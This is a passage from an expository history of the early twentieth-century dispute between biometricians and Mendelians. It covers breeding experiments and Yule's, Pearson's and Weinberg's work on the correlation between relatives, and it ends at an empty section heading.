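Weldon wanted a test in animals too, and in 1902 he set his former student Arthur Darbishire to work on mice. Darbishire crossed albinos with Japanese "waltzing" mice, which run in circles because of an inner ear defect. His waltzers had pale fawn and white coats and, like the albinos, pink eyes. Of the 154 hybrids in his first report, 137 were grey and white, 9 were black and white or whitish, 7 were yellow and whitish, and 1 was grey all over. Hardly any looked like either parent. Darbishire concluded that Mendel's rule of dominance did not apply to these hybrids.

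In 1903 Bateson pointed out that all the hybrids had dark eyes, which that report had left out. He thought that the waltzers and the albinos carried different hidden factors, which together restored something like the colour of a wild mouse. Earlier crosses by the German zoologist Georg von Guaita had already produced grey hybrids from black-and-white waltzers and albinos. Albinism looked recessive. No hybrid was an albino, but when Darbishire mated hybrids with albinos, 111 of the 205 young were albinos and 94 were coloured, against an expected equal split. Waltzing looked recessive as well. None of the hybrids waltzed, but when Darbishire bred them together, 8 of their 37 young did.

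Bateson explained the dark eyes only after they had been observed, and with no limit on hidden factors he could have explained almost any colour. The albino and waltzing ratios are better evidence because Mendel's theory had predicted them. Darbishire gradually came closer to this view. In his second report he accepted that some results might fit a Mendelian hypothesis. In the third he disputed whether albinos bred from hybrids were the same in every respect as those from pure stock, and in the fourth, from 1904, he presented all the results without judging whether Mendel was right.

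Such data on ancestry were easy to misread. A coloured mouse with several albino ancestors is more likely to be a heterozygote than one with none, so it is more likely to have albino young. Albino ancestry will therefore help predict albino young when many litters are pooled, even if it has no influence beyond the alleles the parents carry. Cuénot avoided this problem because every grey parent in his series had an albino parent and so had to be a heterozygote. Darbishire later argued that both theories were true.

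### The British Association meeting of 1904

The two sides met in Cambridge that August, when Bateson was president of the British Association's zoology section. In his address on 18 August he defended the Mendelian approach and called the statistical one a misleading instrument. The next morning Saunders reported on stocks and Charles Hurst, a plant breeder and ally of Bateson's, on rabbits. Both said their results fitted Mendel's theory. Darbishire, who spoke between them, admitted that some of his results also seemed to confirm it.

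Weldon opened the discussion by arguing that, until there were more and better-described experiments, Galton's and Pearson's descriptive statements were preferable to Mendel's "cumbrous and undemonstrable gametic mechanism". Bateson replied after the afternoon's papers that only the Mendelian hypothesis could draw together a great number of facts that had previously seemed incoherent. Pearson then proposed a three-year truce, saying that investigation rather than debate would settle the matter.

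Accounts of the mood at the debate differ. In the Nature report that Shan quotes, the chairman, Sydney Hickson, closes by saying that the debate had been of much value. Davis repeats a livelier version in which the chairman gives up trying to calm the audience and exclaims, "Let them fight it out!" Pearson later recalled that Bateson held up volumes of Biometrika as proof of the biometricians' folly and refused the truce. Reginald Punnett, one of Bateson's collaborators, remembered a complete victory, but he was writing in 1950. Shan suspects that historians have relied heavily on his memories.

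Weldon had a point about the mechanism, since nobody could see what a germ cell carried. Saunders and Bateson had looked for visible differences among the pollen grains of hybrids and found none. But "undemonstrable" was too strong, because crossing a hybrid with a recessive plant tests what the hybrid's germ cells carry, and breeders had done this many times by 1904. Bateson was also nearly as agnostic as Pearson about what factors were made of, and had written in 1900 that nobody knew whether the agent of heredity was even material. His claim was about how characters separate and recombine, which a breeder can check without a microscope.

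### Chestnut horses

The dispute continued without a truce. Late in 1905 Hurst turned to racehorses, whose breeders had recorded coat colours for generations in Weatherby's Stud Book. Hurst (1906), in *On the inheritance of coat colour in horses*, argued that chestnut is recessive to bay and brown. If so, two chestnut parents should have only chestnut foals. Weldon searched the Stud Book and found entries for chestnut parents with foals of another colour. Hurst and Bateson attributed these to mistakes in the records.

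Galton's own table included 68 matings between chestnut horses, all of which produced chestnut foals, and a first sample from the Stud Book agreed with it. When a longer series contained exceptions, the Mendelians rejected them as errors. Pearson, still annoyed about this when he wrote *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, called it circular reasoning.

He was right that nobody can use a rule to decide which records are wrong and then cite the remaining records as proof of the rule. An independent check, such as seeing how often the Stud Book got colours wrong in general, would have avoided the circular reasoning. But a handful of exceptions in a large register is weak evidence against Hurst, because owners and clerks make mistakes. A theory in which chestnut was not recessive would also have to explain why chestnut parents so rarely had foals of any other colour. Sturtevant (1912) later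 concluded, in *A critical examination of recent studies on colour inheritance in horses*, that chestnut probably always breeds true.

Pearson eventually used the theory. From matings between bays and chestnuts, he estimated that 31.5% of the bays carried a factor for chestnut, a calculation that makes sense only if a horse can carry the factor without showing it. Weldon was still working on the horses in the spring of 1906, and he put off a holiday because he could not bear to leave the work unfinished. When Pearson finally persuaded him to take one, he fell ill with pneumonia and died within weeks, aged 46, before the question was settled.

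### Inheritance and evolution by jumps

The quarrel had by then lasted twelve years, and for the first eight it had been about evolution. Bateson's 1904 address still combined evolution and heredity. He defended Mendel and also told his audience that many striking differences between varieties could not have come from continued selection.

Bateson and Saunders wrote in 1902 that Mendel's theory covers only how existing characters pass from parent to offspring, not how they first arise. But they also claimed that one character of each pair must have appeared suddenly, since there were no intermediate forms. Their example was a form of the greater celandine with cut petals. Botanists had recorded its recent origin, and de Vries had shown that it followed Mendel's rule.

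But a new allele can arise in one step even if new species form gradually. The allele's effect may be small, and even an allele with a large effect starts out in a single individual and may need many generations of selection to spread. Two species may also differ by many such alleles, acquired one after another. Weldon could therefore have accepted everything in the campion table and still believed that evolution is gradual.

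Bateson's own findings gave him reasons for doubt. Crosses between species are often sterile or nearly sterile, but he and Saunders knew of no case in which characters followed Mendel's rule and fertility was reduced. They wondered whether the difference between species might lie in some "residue" of the organism that Mendelian factors did not affect. If it did, crosses between varieties of pea or campion could reveal little about how species begin. They were also wary of de Vries, the leading advocate of evolution by jumps, who had reported new forms appearing suddenly among his evening primroses. Some of these plants' pollen was deformed, and Bateson and Saunders suspected that the stock was an old hybrid whose hidden characters were separating.

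The other side shared this confusion. Weldon and Pearson had good evidence that selection works on small differences, and the crab measurements were some of the best. But those measurements were not a reason to reject segregation, because they did not show how crabs inherit frontal breadth.

### What the crosses left unexplained

Segregation worked best for characters that fell into a few clear classes, and breeders tended to choose such characters. In Saunders's campion crosses, for example, every plant was plainly hairy or plainly smooth. But when she crossed the red-flowered species with the white-flowered one, the petals ranged from deep red to very pale pink, the seeds ranged from yellowish grey to black, and the teeth of the seed capsule pointed in all directions between those of the two parents. She published a full set of ratios for hairiness but none for the other characters.

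Bateson and Saunders listed some crosses as exceptions they could not yet explain. Mendel himself had crossed hawkweeds and obtained hybrids that bred true instead of producing offspring of different types. The French botanist Alexis Millardet had crossed strawberries and got plants that looked exactly like one parent and passed on no trace of the other.

Human height was the most serious gap in the Mendelians' case, because the biometricians had studied it most thoroughly. Nobody can arrange crosses between people, and nutrition and illness also affect height. In the text on Queen's University's site, Bateson and Saunders conjectured that height must depend on more than one pair of alleles, and that even four or five pairs might give so many combinations that the result would look like a smooth curve, hiding the segregation. They admitted that the germ cells might instead vary as continuously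 as the people do, and recommended suspending judgment.

In this passage, Bateson and Saunders had an idea about why heights form a smooth curve, but they did not calculate the curve or how closely parents and children would resemble each other if the idea were true. Pearson had measured that resemblance in more than a thousand families, and a Mendelian theory of height would have to produce his figures. Nicholas therefore goes too far in believing that the passage fully anticipated Fisher's solution of 1918.

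## Whether discrete factors can produce continuous traits

Bateson and Saunders had guessed that four or five pairs of alleles might be enough to make human height look continuous. Their guess became known as the multiple-factor hypothesis, which holds that a trait varies continuously because several factors each affect it by a small amount, and that each factor segregates as Mendel's did.

### Three factors, seven classes

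East (1910), in *A Mendelian Interpretation of Variation That Is Apparently Continuous*, used maize as an example, since its ears differ in how many rows of kernels they have. Suppose every ear has at least eight rows, and three factors can add more. Each copy of allele A, B or C adds two rows, while a, b and c add none. There is no dominance. If a breeder crosses a 20-rowed plant (AABBCC) with an eight-rowed one (aabbcc), all the hybrids are AaBbCc and have 14 rows.

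When the hybrids breed together, each offspring receives six copies, and each copy is equally likely to add rows or not. Counting the row-adding copies is like counting heads in six coin tosses. Of the 64 possible outcomes, one has no heads, six have one, 15 have two, and so on.

| Row-adding alleles | Rows | Offspring out of 64 | Different combinations of alleles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
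| 1 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Three factors are enough to put most plants near the middle, with very few as extreme as either grandparent. Plants with the same number of rows can also differ in what they pass on. AaBbCc and AABbcc plants both have 14 rows, but when self-fertilised, the first can have offspring with anything from 8 to 20 rows, and the second only 12, 14 or 16. East noticed that none of the seven combinations in the middle class, which has 14 rows, breeds true. He thought this would undermine the biometricians' belief that the most common class is the type around which the others vary.

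This example still has gaps because rows of kernels come in whole numbers, whereas height can take any value in a range. Suppose the same three factors affect a plant's height, with each row-adding allele adding 2 cm, so that the seven classes run from 100 to 112 cm. Soil and weather scatter the plants around these heights with a standard deviation of 2 cm, or one step. A plant whose alleles would make it 106 cm tall has about a 62% chance of ending up closer to another class's height than to its own. A graph of all the heights has one smooth hump. Even with half as much scatter, the classes would show only as a faint ripple.

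Adding more factors makes the classes harder still to see.

| Factors | Classes | Combinations of alleles | Offspring with all the alleles of one grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 in 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 27 | 1 in 64 |
| 5 | 11 | 243 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 | 21 | 59,049 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

In general, n factors give 2n + 1 classes and 3ⁿ combinations, and one plant in 4ⁿ matches a given grandparent. If the grandparents differ by 12 cm and there are ten factors, adjacent classes differ by only 0.6 cm. Fisher later proved that the distribution approaches the normal curve as the number of factors grows.

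East pointed out that experiments of the time seldom included even 256 plants, the number needed to expect one plant matching a given grandparent when four factors are involved. In a smaller experiment, the grandparents' types would probably not reappear and the trait would seem to blend, so the absence of Mendelian ratios was weak evidence against segregation. But a smooth curve was no evidence for segregation either, since blending or the weather could also produce one. Breeders needed to separate hereditary variation from the rest, and then find some sign that the hereditary part segregated.

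### Johannsen's beans

Wilhelm Johannsen, a Danish plant physiologist, solved the first problem in 1903. Beans normally fertilise themselves, so after many generations nearly all their factors are homozygous. Johannsen called the self-fertilised descendants of a single plant a pure line. He raised 19 lines from one commercial variety, and their average seed weights ranged from about 0.35 to 0.64 grams. Seed weight also varied within each line.

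He then planted the lightest and heaviest beans from within a line and repeated this for several generations. According to the University of Hamburg, the line's average weight did not change. In the sixth harvest of one line, the light mother beans had averaged 0.56 grams and the heavy ones 0.81, but their offspring averaged 0.69 and 0.68. Differences within a line came from conditions such as a bean's place in the pod and were not inherited.

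Selection did work on the original mixture of lines, because a heavy bean was more likely to come from a heavy line. This let Johannsen explain Galton's regression. Some beans are heavy because of their line and others because they grew in good conditions, and only the first advantage is hereditary. The offspring of heavy beans should therefore be heavier than average, but less so than their parents.

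Johannsen introduced the terms "genotype" and "phenotype" in a 1909 textbook, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction*. Biologists now use "genotype" for an organism's hereditary make-up and "phenotype" for what we can observe, such as a bean's weight. *One of world's best ideas* (White, 2014) quotes a caption in which Johannsen explains that inspecting a single bean rarely reveals its line, because the lines overlap. *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion about the old controversy that there are always continuous transitions between phenotypes, but "the real genotypic differences are discontinuous".

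The bean experiment does not fully support that verdict. Johannsen had shown that lines differ in stable, hereditary ways, but he would have had to cross them to find out whether Mendelian factors caused the differences. His 19 averages also could not rule out a continuous range of hereditary types. Yule admired the work but told Johannsen that he would go on assuming continuity until he saw strong proof against it. Pearson and Weldon thought the results supported their own view, and Pearson dismissed the experiment as statistically incompetent. Yule publicly defended Johannsen, saying that Pearson had misunderstood Johannsen's theory.

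### Several factors for one colour

At the Svalöf plant-breeding station in Sweden, Herman Nilsson-Ehle found evidence that several factors affected one character. He began with oats. The Virtual Laboratory, an online history of experimental biology, gives one of his counts as 207 black, 8 grey and 4 white, which is far from a 3:1 ratio.

*Plantbreeding at Svalöf* (Müller-Wille 2008) traces Nilsson-Ehle's reasoning through his field notes. Nilsson-Ehle first assumed one factor for black and one for grey, with black hiding grey. This should give black, grey and white in a 12:3:1 ratio, or about 164, 41 and 14 of the 219 oats. In 1908 he instead proposed two factors for black, either of which was enough to make the seed black. The expected ratio is then 15 black to 1 of any other colour, or about 205 to 14, and the count was 207 to 12. The fit is good, but Nilsson-Ehle had changed his assumption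 to suit the data.

Nilsson-Ehle's wheat crosses, published in 1909, provided a better test. East reports that most crosses between red-seeded and white-seeded varieties gave the usual 3:1 ratio in the second generation, but a cross with an old red variety from northern Sweden appeared to give 63:1. Nilsson-Ehle explained this with three factors for red, any one of which was enough to make the seed red. A plant has white seeds only if it lacks the red allele in both copies of all three factors, and the chance of that is ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64.

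The same hypothesis predicts how the second generation will breed. Out of every 64 plants, 37 should have only red offspring. Another 8 should have red and white offspring in a 63:1 ratio, 12 in a 15:1 ratio and 6 in a 3:1 ratio, and one should have only white offspring. Nilsson-Ehle tested 78 plants, and East found the results close enough to these proportions to be convincing. None of the 78 was pure white, though a sample that small had about a 29% chance of including no such plant. The main evidence for three factors is therefore the next generation, in which a single cross produced families with three different ratios.

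Red and white wheat are two classes, but East's yellow maize was closer to a continuous trait. East crossed a white variety with a yellow one and got an ear with roughly equal numbers of medium yellow and light yellow kernels. He inferred that the medium kernels carried two different factors for yellow and the light ones only one. If so, the two groups should give different ratios when grown and self-fertilised.

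| Kernels planted | Yellow offspring | White offspring | Ratio | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium yellow | 3,207 | 227 | 14.1 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| Light yellow | 3,111 | 1,098 | 2.8 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

East could separate yellow from white in these ears, but he called his division between dark and light yellow very arbitrary because the shades graded into each other. Just two factors, together with small differences in the light reaching the kernels, were enough to blur the classes.

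His case for the number of rows was weaker. To gauge the effect of the environment, he compared ears growing on the same stalk and found that they rarely differed by more than two rows, or one step in his scheme. But he had few exact counts from the second generation of his crosses. Also, if two 12-rowed varieties owe their extra four rows to different factors, crossing them should sometimes lead to 16-rowed ears, but he knew of no such case. He offered the scheme only as a suggestion toward a working hypothesis.

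### East's long and short flowers

A better test was to compare how much the generations vary. If two inbred varieties are homozygous, all their hybrids have the same genotype, so only the environment can make them differ. In the second generation the alleles segregate, and the plants should vary much more. Simple blending gives no reason to expect this increase.

East made this comparison with the flowers of a wild tobacco, *Nicotiana longiflora*. The length of the flower's tube depends very little on growing conditions. His 1916 paper is in the Bussey Institution's *Contributions from the Laboratory of Genetics* (1919).

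| Plants | Number measured | Average length (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-flowered variety, 1911 | 125 | 40.5 | 1.75 |
| Long-flowered variety, 1911 | 88 | 93.2 | 2.29 |
| First-generation hybrids | 173 | 63.5 | 2.92 |
| Second generation, first family | 211 | 67.5 | 5.91 |
| Second generation, second family | 233 | 69.8 | 6.79 |

The standard deviation roughly doubled between the first generation and the second. Squaring the standard deviations gives a variance of about 8.5 for the first-generation hybrids and 35 and 46 for the two second-generation families. If the hybrids' variance is all environmental, segregation added about 26 to the variance in one family and 38 in the other.

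These figures also give a rough estimate of the number of factors. Suppose n equal, additive factors account for the whole difference D between the two varieties. Each of a plant's 2n copies adds either D/2n or nothing, with equal probability, and so contributes (D/2n)²/4 to the variance. Together they contribute D²/8n. D is about 53 mm, so East's results imply between 9 and 13 factors. The true number could well be higher, since the estimate is too low if the factors have unequal effects or tend to be inherited together.

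With ten factors, only about one second-generation plant in a million would have all the alleles of a given grandparent, so it is not surprising that none of East's 444 plants matched the average of either variety. East got much closer within a few generations of selection, because each round started from plants that already had more of the alleles he wanted. By the fifth generation, after growing only a few families, he had one averaging 42 mm and another averaging 88 mm.

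Macmillan's *Applying Statistics to the Study of a Polygenic Characteristic*, a textbook account of the cross, treats the original varieties as completely homozygous. East, who was more careful, thought they were only nearly homozygous and acknowledged that the hybrids varied slightly more than either parent variety. A sceptic could take this difference as a sign that crossing itself increases variation.

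William Castle, a geneticist and East's colleague at Harvard, was such a sceptic. In 1914 he wrote that the greater variability of the second generation was the only evidence for Mendelian inheritance of size. East replied that several other predictions followed from the hypothesis. Second-generation plants of different sizes should have offspring with different average sizes, for instance, and the averages of his nine third-generation families ranged from 50 to 80 mm. These families should also vary less than the second generation, and all nine did, relative to their average size.

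East also predicted that, with continued self-fertilisation, no family would vary more than the one its parent came from, but two of his six fourth- and fifth-generation families did. He warned against relying too much on such figures from small populations, and differences between growing seasons could also have contributed to the extra variation. These exceptions weaken that prediction but do little to explain away the large differences between the family averages.

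### Castle's rats

Castle's own evidence came from hooded rats, which are white with a black head and a black stripe down the back. The hooded pattern behaves as a simple Mendelian recessive in crosses with wild rats. But the amount of black varies continuously among hooded rats, from a small patch on the head to a mostly dark back.

Castle and John Phillips bred the darkest rats together in one line and the palest in another. By 1914, after 13 generations, the two lines no longer overlapped and both had moved beyond the range of the original stock. When Castle and Phillips reversed the selection, the coats began to change back. Castle concluded that selection had altered the hooded factor itself, which would mean that factors were not the fixed units most Mendelians supposed.

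His critics thought selection had sorted factors without changing them. On their account, one factor determined whether a rat was hooded, and several others, called modifiers, affected how much black it had. Castle's rats were not a pure line, so they could have started with many different combinations of modifiers. Selection would bring together the alleles for more black in one line and those for less black in the other. This could take many generations and produce rats more extreme than any in the original stock. Castle's side could fairly object that this approach could explain any result, since geneticists were free to suppose as many modifiers as they needed.

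East and H. K. Hayes tested the two explanations using the number of leaves on commercial tobacco plants, which hardly changes even when a plant is starved in a small pot. Johannsen's critics had suggested that selection in his beans might have worked too slowly for him to notice. East and Hayes therefore selected for more and fewer leaves in several families descended from one cross. They argued that selection should affect every family equally if it changes the factors, but should stop working sooner in some families than in others if it only sorts them, because some have fewer heterozygous factors left.

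The paper, also in the Bussey Institution volume, reports that families responded very differently to selection. In one family, descended from a plant with 23 leaves, selection at one of East and Hayes's growing sites produced a line averaging 20.9 leaves and another averaging 29.7. Other families changed much less. This supports the view that selection sorts existing factors, though families could also respond differently if some had factors that changed more easily.

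Castle eventually made a more direct test with his rats. He crossed each line with wild rats, bred the hybrids together to recover hooded grandchildren, and repeated the process with those grandchildren. The difference between the lines should persist if selection had altered the hooded factor, but shrink if selection had collected modifiers, because alleles from the wild rats would replace them. After three rounds, only about an eighth of the alleles at unrelated factors would still come from the selected line. By then, hooded rats from the two lines had become nearly alike, mainly because those from the pale line were much darker. In 1919 Castle accepted that selection had worked through modifiers.

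### From curves to correlations

Castle conceded only after Fisher's paper appeared, but the case that discrete factors can produce continuous traits was already strong. Pearson and Weldon could not validly use smooth variation as an argument against Mendel, and Mendelians had no reason to deny that small differences were hereditary. A population with many heterozygotes can also produce many combinations of factors for gradual selection to act on.

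But Pearson's main objection was that his Mendelian model predicted weaker resemblance between relatives than he had measured, and the shape of a distribution does not show how strongly relatives resemble each other. Two populations could have identical bell curves for height even if all the variation in one came from Mendelian factors and all the variation in the other came from random differences in food and illness. Parents and children would resemble each other only in the first population. East's experiments could not show how strongly human relatives should resemble each other under Mendelian inheritance either. He started with two inbred varieties and controlled every mating, so the two alleles of each factor that differed between them were equally common in his second generation. In a human population, one allele may be much rarer than the other, and people choose their own partners.

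## Whether resemblance between relatives ruled out Mendelian inheritance

In 1904 Pearson worked out how closely relatives would resemble each other if a measured trait depended on many Mendelian factors. He imagined a population that descended from a cross between two pure types and had mated at random ever since. Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, lists Pearson's other assumptions: the n factors are equally important, their effects add up, the two alleles of each factor are equally common, and dominance is complete.

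Under these assumptions, the correlation should be 1/3 between parent and child and 5/12 between siblings. Pearson's family measurements had given an average parent-child correlation of 0.46.

### Where one third comes from

In a simple case, a single factor has two alleles, A and a. A quarter of the population is AA, half is Aa and a quarter is aa, and only the aa people look different.

An aa parent always passes on a, and a partner chosen at random does so half the time, so half their children are aa. Among parents who show the dominant character, a third are AA and two-thirds are Aa, so they pass on a only a third of the time. Their partners also pass it on half the time, so a sixth of their children are aa. The two proportions differ by 1/2 − 1/6, or 1/3. This difference is the regression of child on parent, and it is also the correlation because the trait varies equally in both generations.

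An aa child must have received a from both parents. A parent who has passed on a once is as likely to be aa as Aa, so the chance of passing it on again is the average of 1 and ½, which is ¾. The chance that both parents pass it on to a sibling is ¾ × ¾, or 9/16. Since a quarter of all children are aa, 7/48 of the siblings of children with the dominant character must be aa.

| Pair | Chance of aa if the relative is aa | Chance of aa if the relative shows the dominant character | Difference (the correlation) |
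|---|---|---|---|
| Child, given a parent | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3, or 0.33 |
| Child, given a sibling | 9/16 | 7/48 | 5/12, or 0.42 |

With n factors of this kind, the total variance and the part that relatives share are both n times as large, so the correlation stays the same. Extra factors turn a few classes into a smooth curve without making parents and children more alike, so the multiple-factor hypothesis could not answer Pearson by itself. Yule later set the parent–child calculation as an exercise in his textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*.

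The correlation between siblings does not depend on family size, because the parents' genes are drawn afresh for each child, like another toss of a coin. As Fisher explains in a footnote, several writers thought otherwise because they assumed that a family of four would contain exactly one child of each of four equally likely types. Two heterozygous parents with four children would then always have exactly one aa child, who could never have an aa sibling. If every family had four children, this assumption would lower the correlation from 5/12 to 2/9. Pearson had suggested the right approach in the 1904 paper, yet two papers published in 1910 repeated the mistake.

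### Why Pearson thought the measurements counted against Mendel

Hill (2018), in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*, quotes three conclusions from Pearson: the parental correlation was markedly greater than 1/3 and nearer 0.45 or 0.5, it varied slightly from character to character, and it did not seem to be exactly the same in all species. Pearson therefore rejected Mendel's theory as the basis for the inheritance of measured traits.

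The mismatch was too large to be sampling error. With about a thousand pairs of relatives, the standard error of a correlation near 0.46 is about 0.025, so the measured figure was some five standard errors above the 1/3 predicted by Pearson's Mendelian model. Allowing for accidents of food and illness would widen the gap, since anything that affects parents and children independently weakens their resemblance. The model also gave the same correlation for every trait, but Pearson's measured correlation between father and son was 0.51 for stature and 0.42 for the forearm.

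Hill attributes the rejection to Pearson's dogmatism and his devotion to continuous models. These traits may explain why Pearson did not look for a better Mendelian model. But his arithmetic for parents and children was correct, and nobody had yet published a Mendelian calculation that gave the observed figures.

Pearson held Mendel's theory to a stricter standard than Galton's. Galton's weights imply correlations of 0.30 between parent and child and 0.40 between brothers, which are even further from the measurements than the 0.33 and 0.42 implied by Mendel's theory with complete dominance. Pearson had responded to such problems by adjusting Galton's weights to fit the data. He could have adjusted the degree of dominance in the same way, because Mendel's theory does not require dominance to be complete.

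### Yule's first argument: ancestry in a Mendelian population

Two years before Pearson's paper, Yule had argued that the two theories did not conflict. He worked out what happens when the descendants of a cross interbreed freely, and wrote that Mendel's laws "lead directly to a special case" of the law of ancestral heredity (quoted by Walton and colleagues).

Resemblance between relatives is compatible with Mendelian inheritance because ancestors' characters are evidence of which alleles the parents carry. Suppose two parents both show the dominant character, in a randomly mating population where the two alleles are equally common. If nothing is known about the grandparents, the couple's child has a 1 in 9 chance of showing the recessive character. If each parent had a parent who showed the recessive character, both carry the recessive allele, and the chance is 1 in 4.

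| What is known about the grandparents | Chance that a child is recessive |
|---|---|
| Each parent had one recessive parent | 1/4 |
| Nothing | 1/9 |
| All four showed the dominant character | 1/16 |

Both parents must be heterozygotes in the first row, while each has only an even chance of being one in the last. The parents look the same in every row, but the grandparents change the forecast by a factor of four.

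Pearson's Mendelian model also gives numbers close to Galton's. Its correlation with an ancestor halves with each generation, from 1/3 for a parent to 1/6 for a grandparent and 1/12 for a great-grandparent, while Galton's weights give 0.30, 0.15 and 0.075. For a complete pedigree, the best weights calculated from the Mendelian correlations are about 0.56 for the parents' average deviation, 0.25 for the grandparents' and 0.11 for the great-grandparents', compared with Galton's ½, ¼ and ⅛.

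Yule was therefore right that a Mendelian population can obey a law of ancestral heredity, and Weldon was wrong to treat the influence of ancestry as evidence against Mendel. But Yule's argument did not explain the correlations for height. If Mendelian factors with complete dominance produce nearly the same correlations as Galton's weights, both sets of correlations are too low for Pearson's families. Tabery (2003), in *The "Evolutionary Synthesis" of George Udny Yule*, argues that Bateson and the biometricians had good reasons not to endorse Yule's account, and that personal animosity had not simply blinded them to it.

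Pearson eventually made a similar argument himself. In the manuscript of his 1909 paper *Theory of Ancestral Contributions in Heredity*, he discussed Darbishire's finding that ancestry had no effect in a simple Mendelian case. Pearson predicted that ancestry would matter if Darbishire bred from a randomly mating population with all its types in the right proportions. This result, he wrote, would be "just as good a proof" of Mendelism as the earlier one, and failure to find it would refute the theory. He supported the prediction with a table of the offspring expected from different sets of grandparents, and concluded that an "ancestral contribution" did exist.

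By then Pearson no longer saw the ancestral law and Mendel's theory as alternatives, at least on paper, though he still doubted that segregation was universal.

### Yule's second argument: intermediate heterozygotes

Yule answered the objection about height in 1906, at a conference on genetics whose report the Royal Horticultural Society published. His note was little more than two pages long. He imagined a length, such as a person's height, as a row of segments, with a different factor controlling each one. A segment has length a in the dominant homozygote, b in the heterozygote and c in the recessive homozygote. As in Pearson's model, mating is random and the alleles are equally common. The correlation between parent and child is then

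R = (a − c)² / [2(a − c)² + (a − 2b + c)²]

The last term, a − 2b + c, measures how far the heterozygote is from the midpoint between the homozygotes. If dominance is complete, b equals a and R is 1/3, which is Pearson's result. If the heterozygote is at the midpoint, the term is zero and R rises to 1/2.

| Recessive homozygote | Heterozygote | Dominant homozygote | Parent–child correlation | Grandparent–child correlation |
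|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The children's averages show why dominance lowers the correlation. If parents take partners at random, the children of dominant homozygotes have segments averaging (a + b)/2, those of heterozygotes (a + 2b + c)/4, and those of recessive homozygotes (b + c)/2. Successive averages differ by (a − c)/4 whatever the value of b, so each extra copy of the dominant allele in a parent adds the same amount to the children's average. Under complete dominance, though, the second copy adds nothing to the parent's own length, which makes that length a poorer guide to the children's.

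Pearson's figures of 0.45 to 0.5 now fell within the range that Mendelian factors could produce. Yule thought they probably indicated an absence of dominance, which he did not find very improbable for traits like stature and span. Hill quotes Yule's conclusion that the theory was "much more flexible than would appear from Professor Pearson's work". This flexibility also accounted for Pearson's second and third findings, since the degree of dominance could differ between traits or species.

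A flexible theory is harder to refute, and Yule had chosen the assumption that fitted the data without showing that heterozygotes for height are intermediate. East's tobacco hybrids later provided some independent support, because their flowers averaged only about 3 mm below the midpoint between the two parent varieties. This result rules out complete dominance of all the alleles for length, but it does not prove that each factor lacked dominance, because some alleles for long flowers could have been dominant and others recessive.

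A correlation well above 1/2 would still have been a problem for Yule's model, but he noted that assortative mating could produce one. Pearson's figure of 0.51 for stature came from a population in which tall people tended to marry each other.

### Dominance and environment look the same

Yule also let the environment affect the length of each segment. If the environment affects all three types equally and gives each segment a variance of s², the denominator of his formula increases by 16s² and the correlation falls.

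Suppose that in one population the three types have segments of 0, 4 and 4 cm, and the environment has no effect. In a second, the types average 0, 2 and 4 cm, and the environment adds a variance of 1 cm² to each segment. In both populations, the variance per segment is 3 cm², the correlation between parent and child is 1/3, and the correlation between grandparent and child is 1/6. Nobody could tell from these figures that the first population has complete dominance and no environmental variation, while the second has no dominance and gets a third of its variance from the environment.

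Yule concluded that correlations alone could never distinguish the effects of dominance from those of upbringing. A low correlation would therefore not show how much of a trait's variation was hereditary. The forearm's correlation of 0.42 could mean that its factors show more dominance than those for stature, or that upbringing affects the forearm more than it affects stature.

His calculation covered parents and more distant ancestors, and he was right about them. Fisher later found that the claim fails for siblings. Dominance lowers their correlation only half as much, and he used this exception to separate the effects of dominance from those of environment.

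When the heterozygotes are intermediate and the environment has no effect, the correlations with ancestors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Yule pointed out that this series involves no "ancestral inheritance" in the proper sense, because once the parents' measurements are known, those of remoter ancestors do not improve the forecast. Grandparents' measurements help only when dominance or environment hides what the parents carry. Mendelian inheritance could therefore account for the biometricians' high parental correlation, but the closer that correlation came to 1/2 under random mating, the less the law of ancestral heredity could add to a forecast from the parents alone.

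### Weinberg's shared environments

Weinberg, a physician in Germany who also studied inheritance, published a paper on random mating in 1908, as did Hardy. He published two long papers on measured traits in 1909, then summarised and extended them in 1910. Hill finds that Weinberg's models fully accommodate Yule's, though Weinberg did not mention Yule. Weinberg derived formulas for the variation that one factor or many would produce. He also discussed epistasis, in which the effects of different factors do not simply add up, but did not work out how it would alter the resemblance between relatives.

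Weinberg's most important addition was to point out that relatives often share an environment. Yule had treated environmental effects as acting on each person separately, so they could only weaken the resemblance between relatives. But family members who eat the same food and catch the same diseases may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their alleles. A correlation combines this resemblance with the hereditary kind, so a high correlation was as hard to interpret as a low one.

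Weinberg thought this was where Pearson had gone wrong. He wrote that dominance was not the stumbling block in the dispute. He blamed the English biometricians for an "insufficient accounting for the influence of the environment" and for overvaluing statistics, which he thought could supplement breeding experiments but not replace them.

Shared environment could in principle close Pearson's gap without any change to his assumption of complete dominance, but its effect would have to be large. If the environment caused 30% of the variance in a trait, Mendelian factors with complete dominance would contribute only 0.23 to the correlation between parent and child. For the total to reach 0.46, the environments in which parents and children grew up would need a correlation of about 0.75, even though a generation separates their childhoods. Weinberg was right that Pearson had neglected the environment,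 but height is a poor example of the mistake. Hill says that height is highly heritable and that siblings' shared environment contributes little to its variation.

Weinberg had few readers. The geneticist James Crow later suggested that others generally ignored him because he wrote in German. Hill adds that the papers were difficult, and that the 1910 one remains so in English translation. Weinberg also did little to publicise his work. By 1910 he knew that Hardy had independently reached the same result about random mating, but he does not seem to have told Hardy or Pearson. Geneticists called the result Hardy's law until 1943, when Curt Stern drew attention to Weinberg's paper. Fisher probably knew nothing of Weinberg's work on measured traits, and so had to solve several of the same problems himself.

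### Which assumption failed

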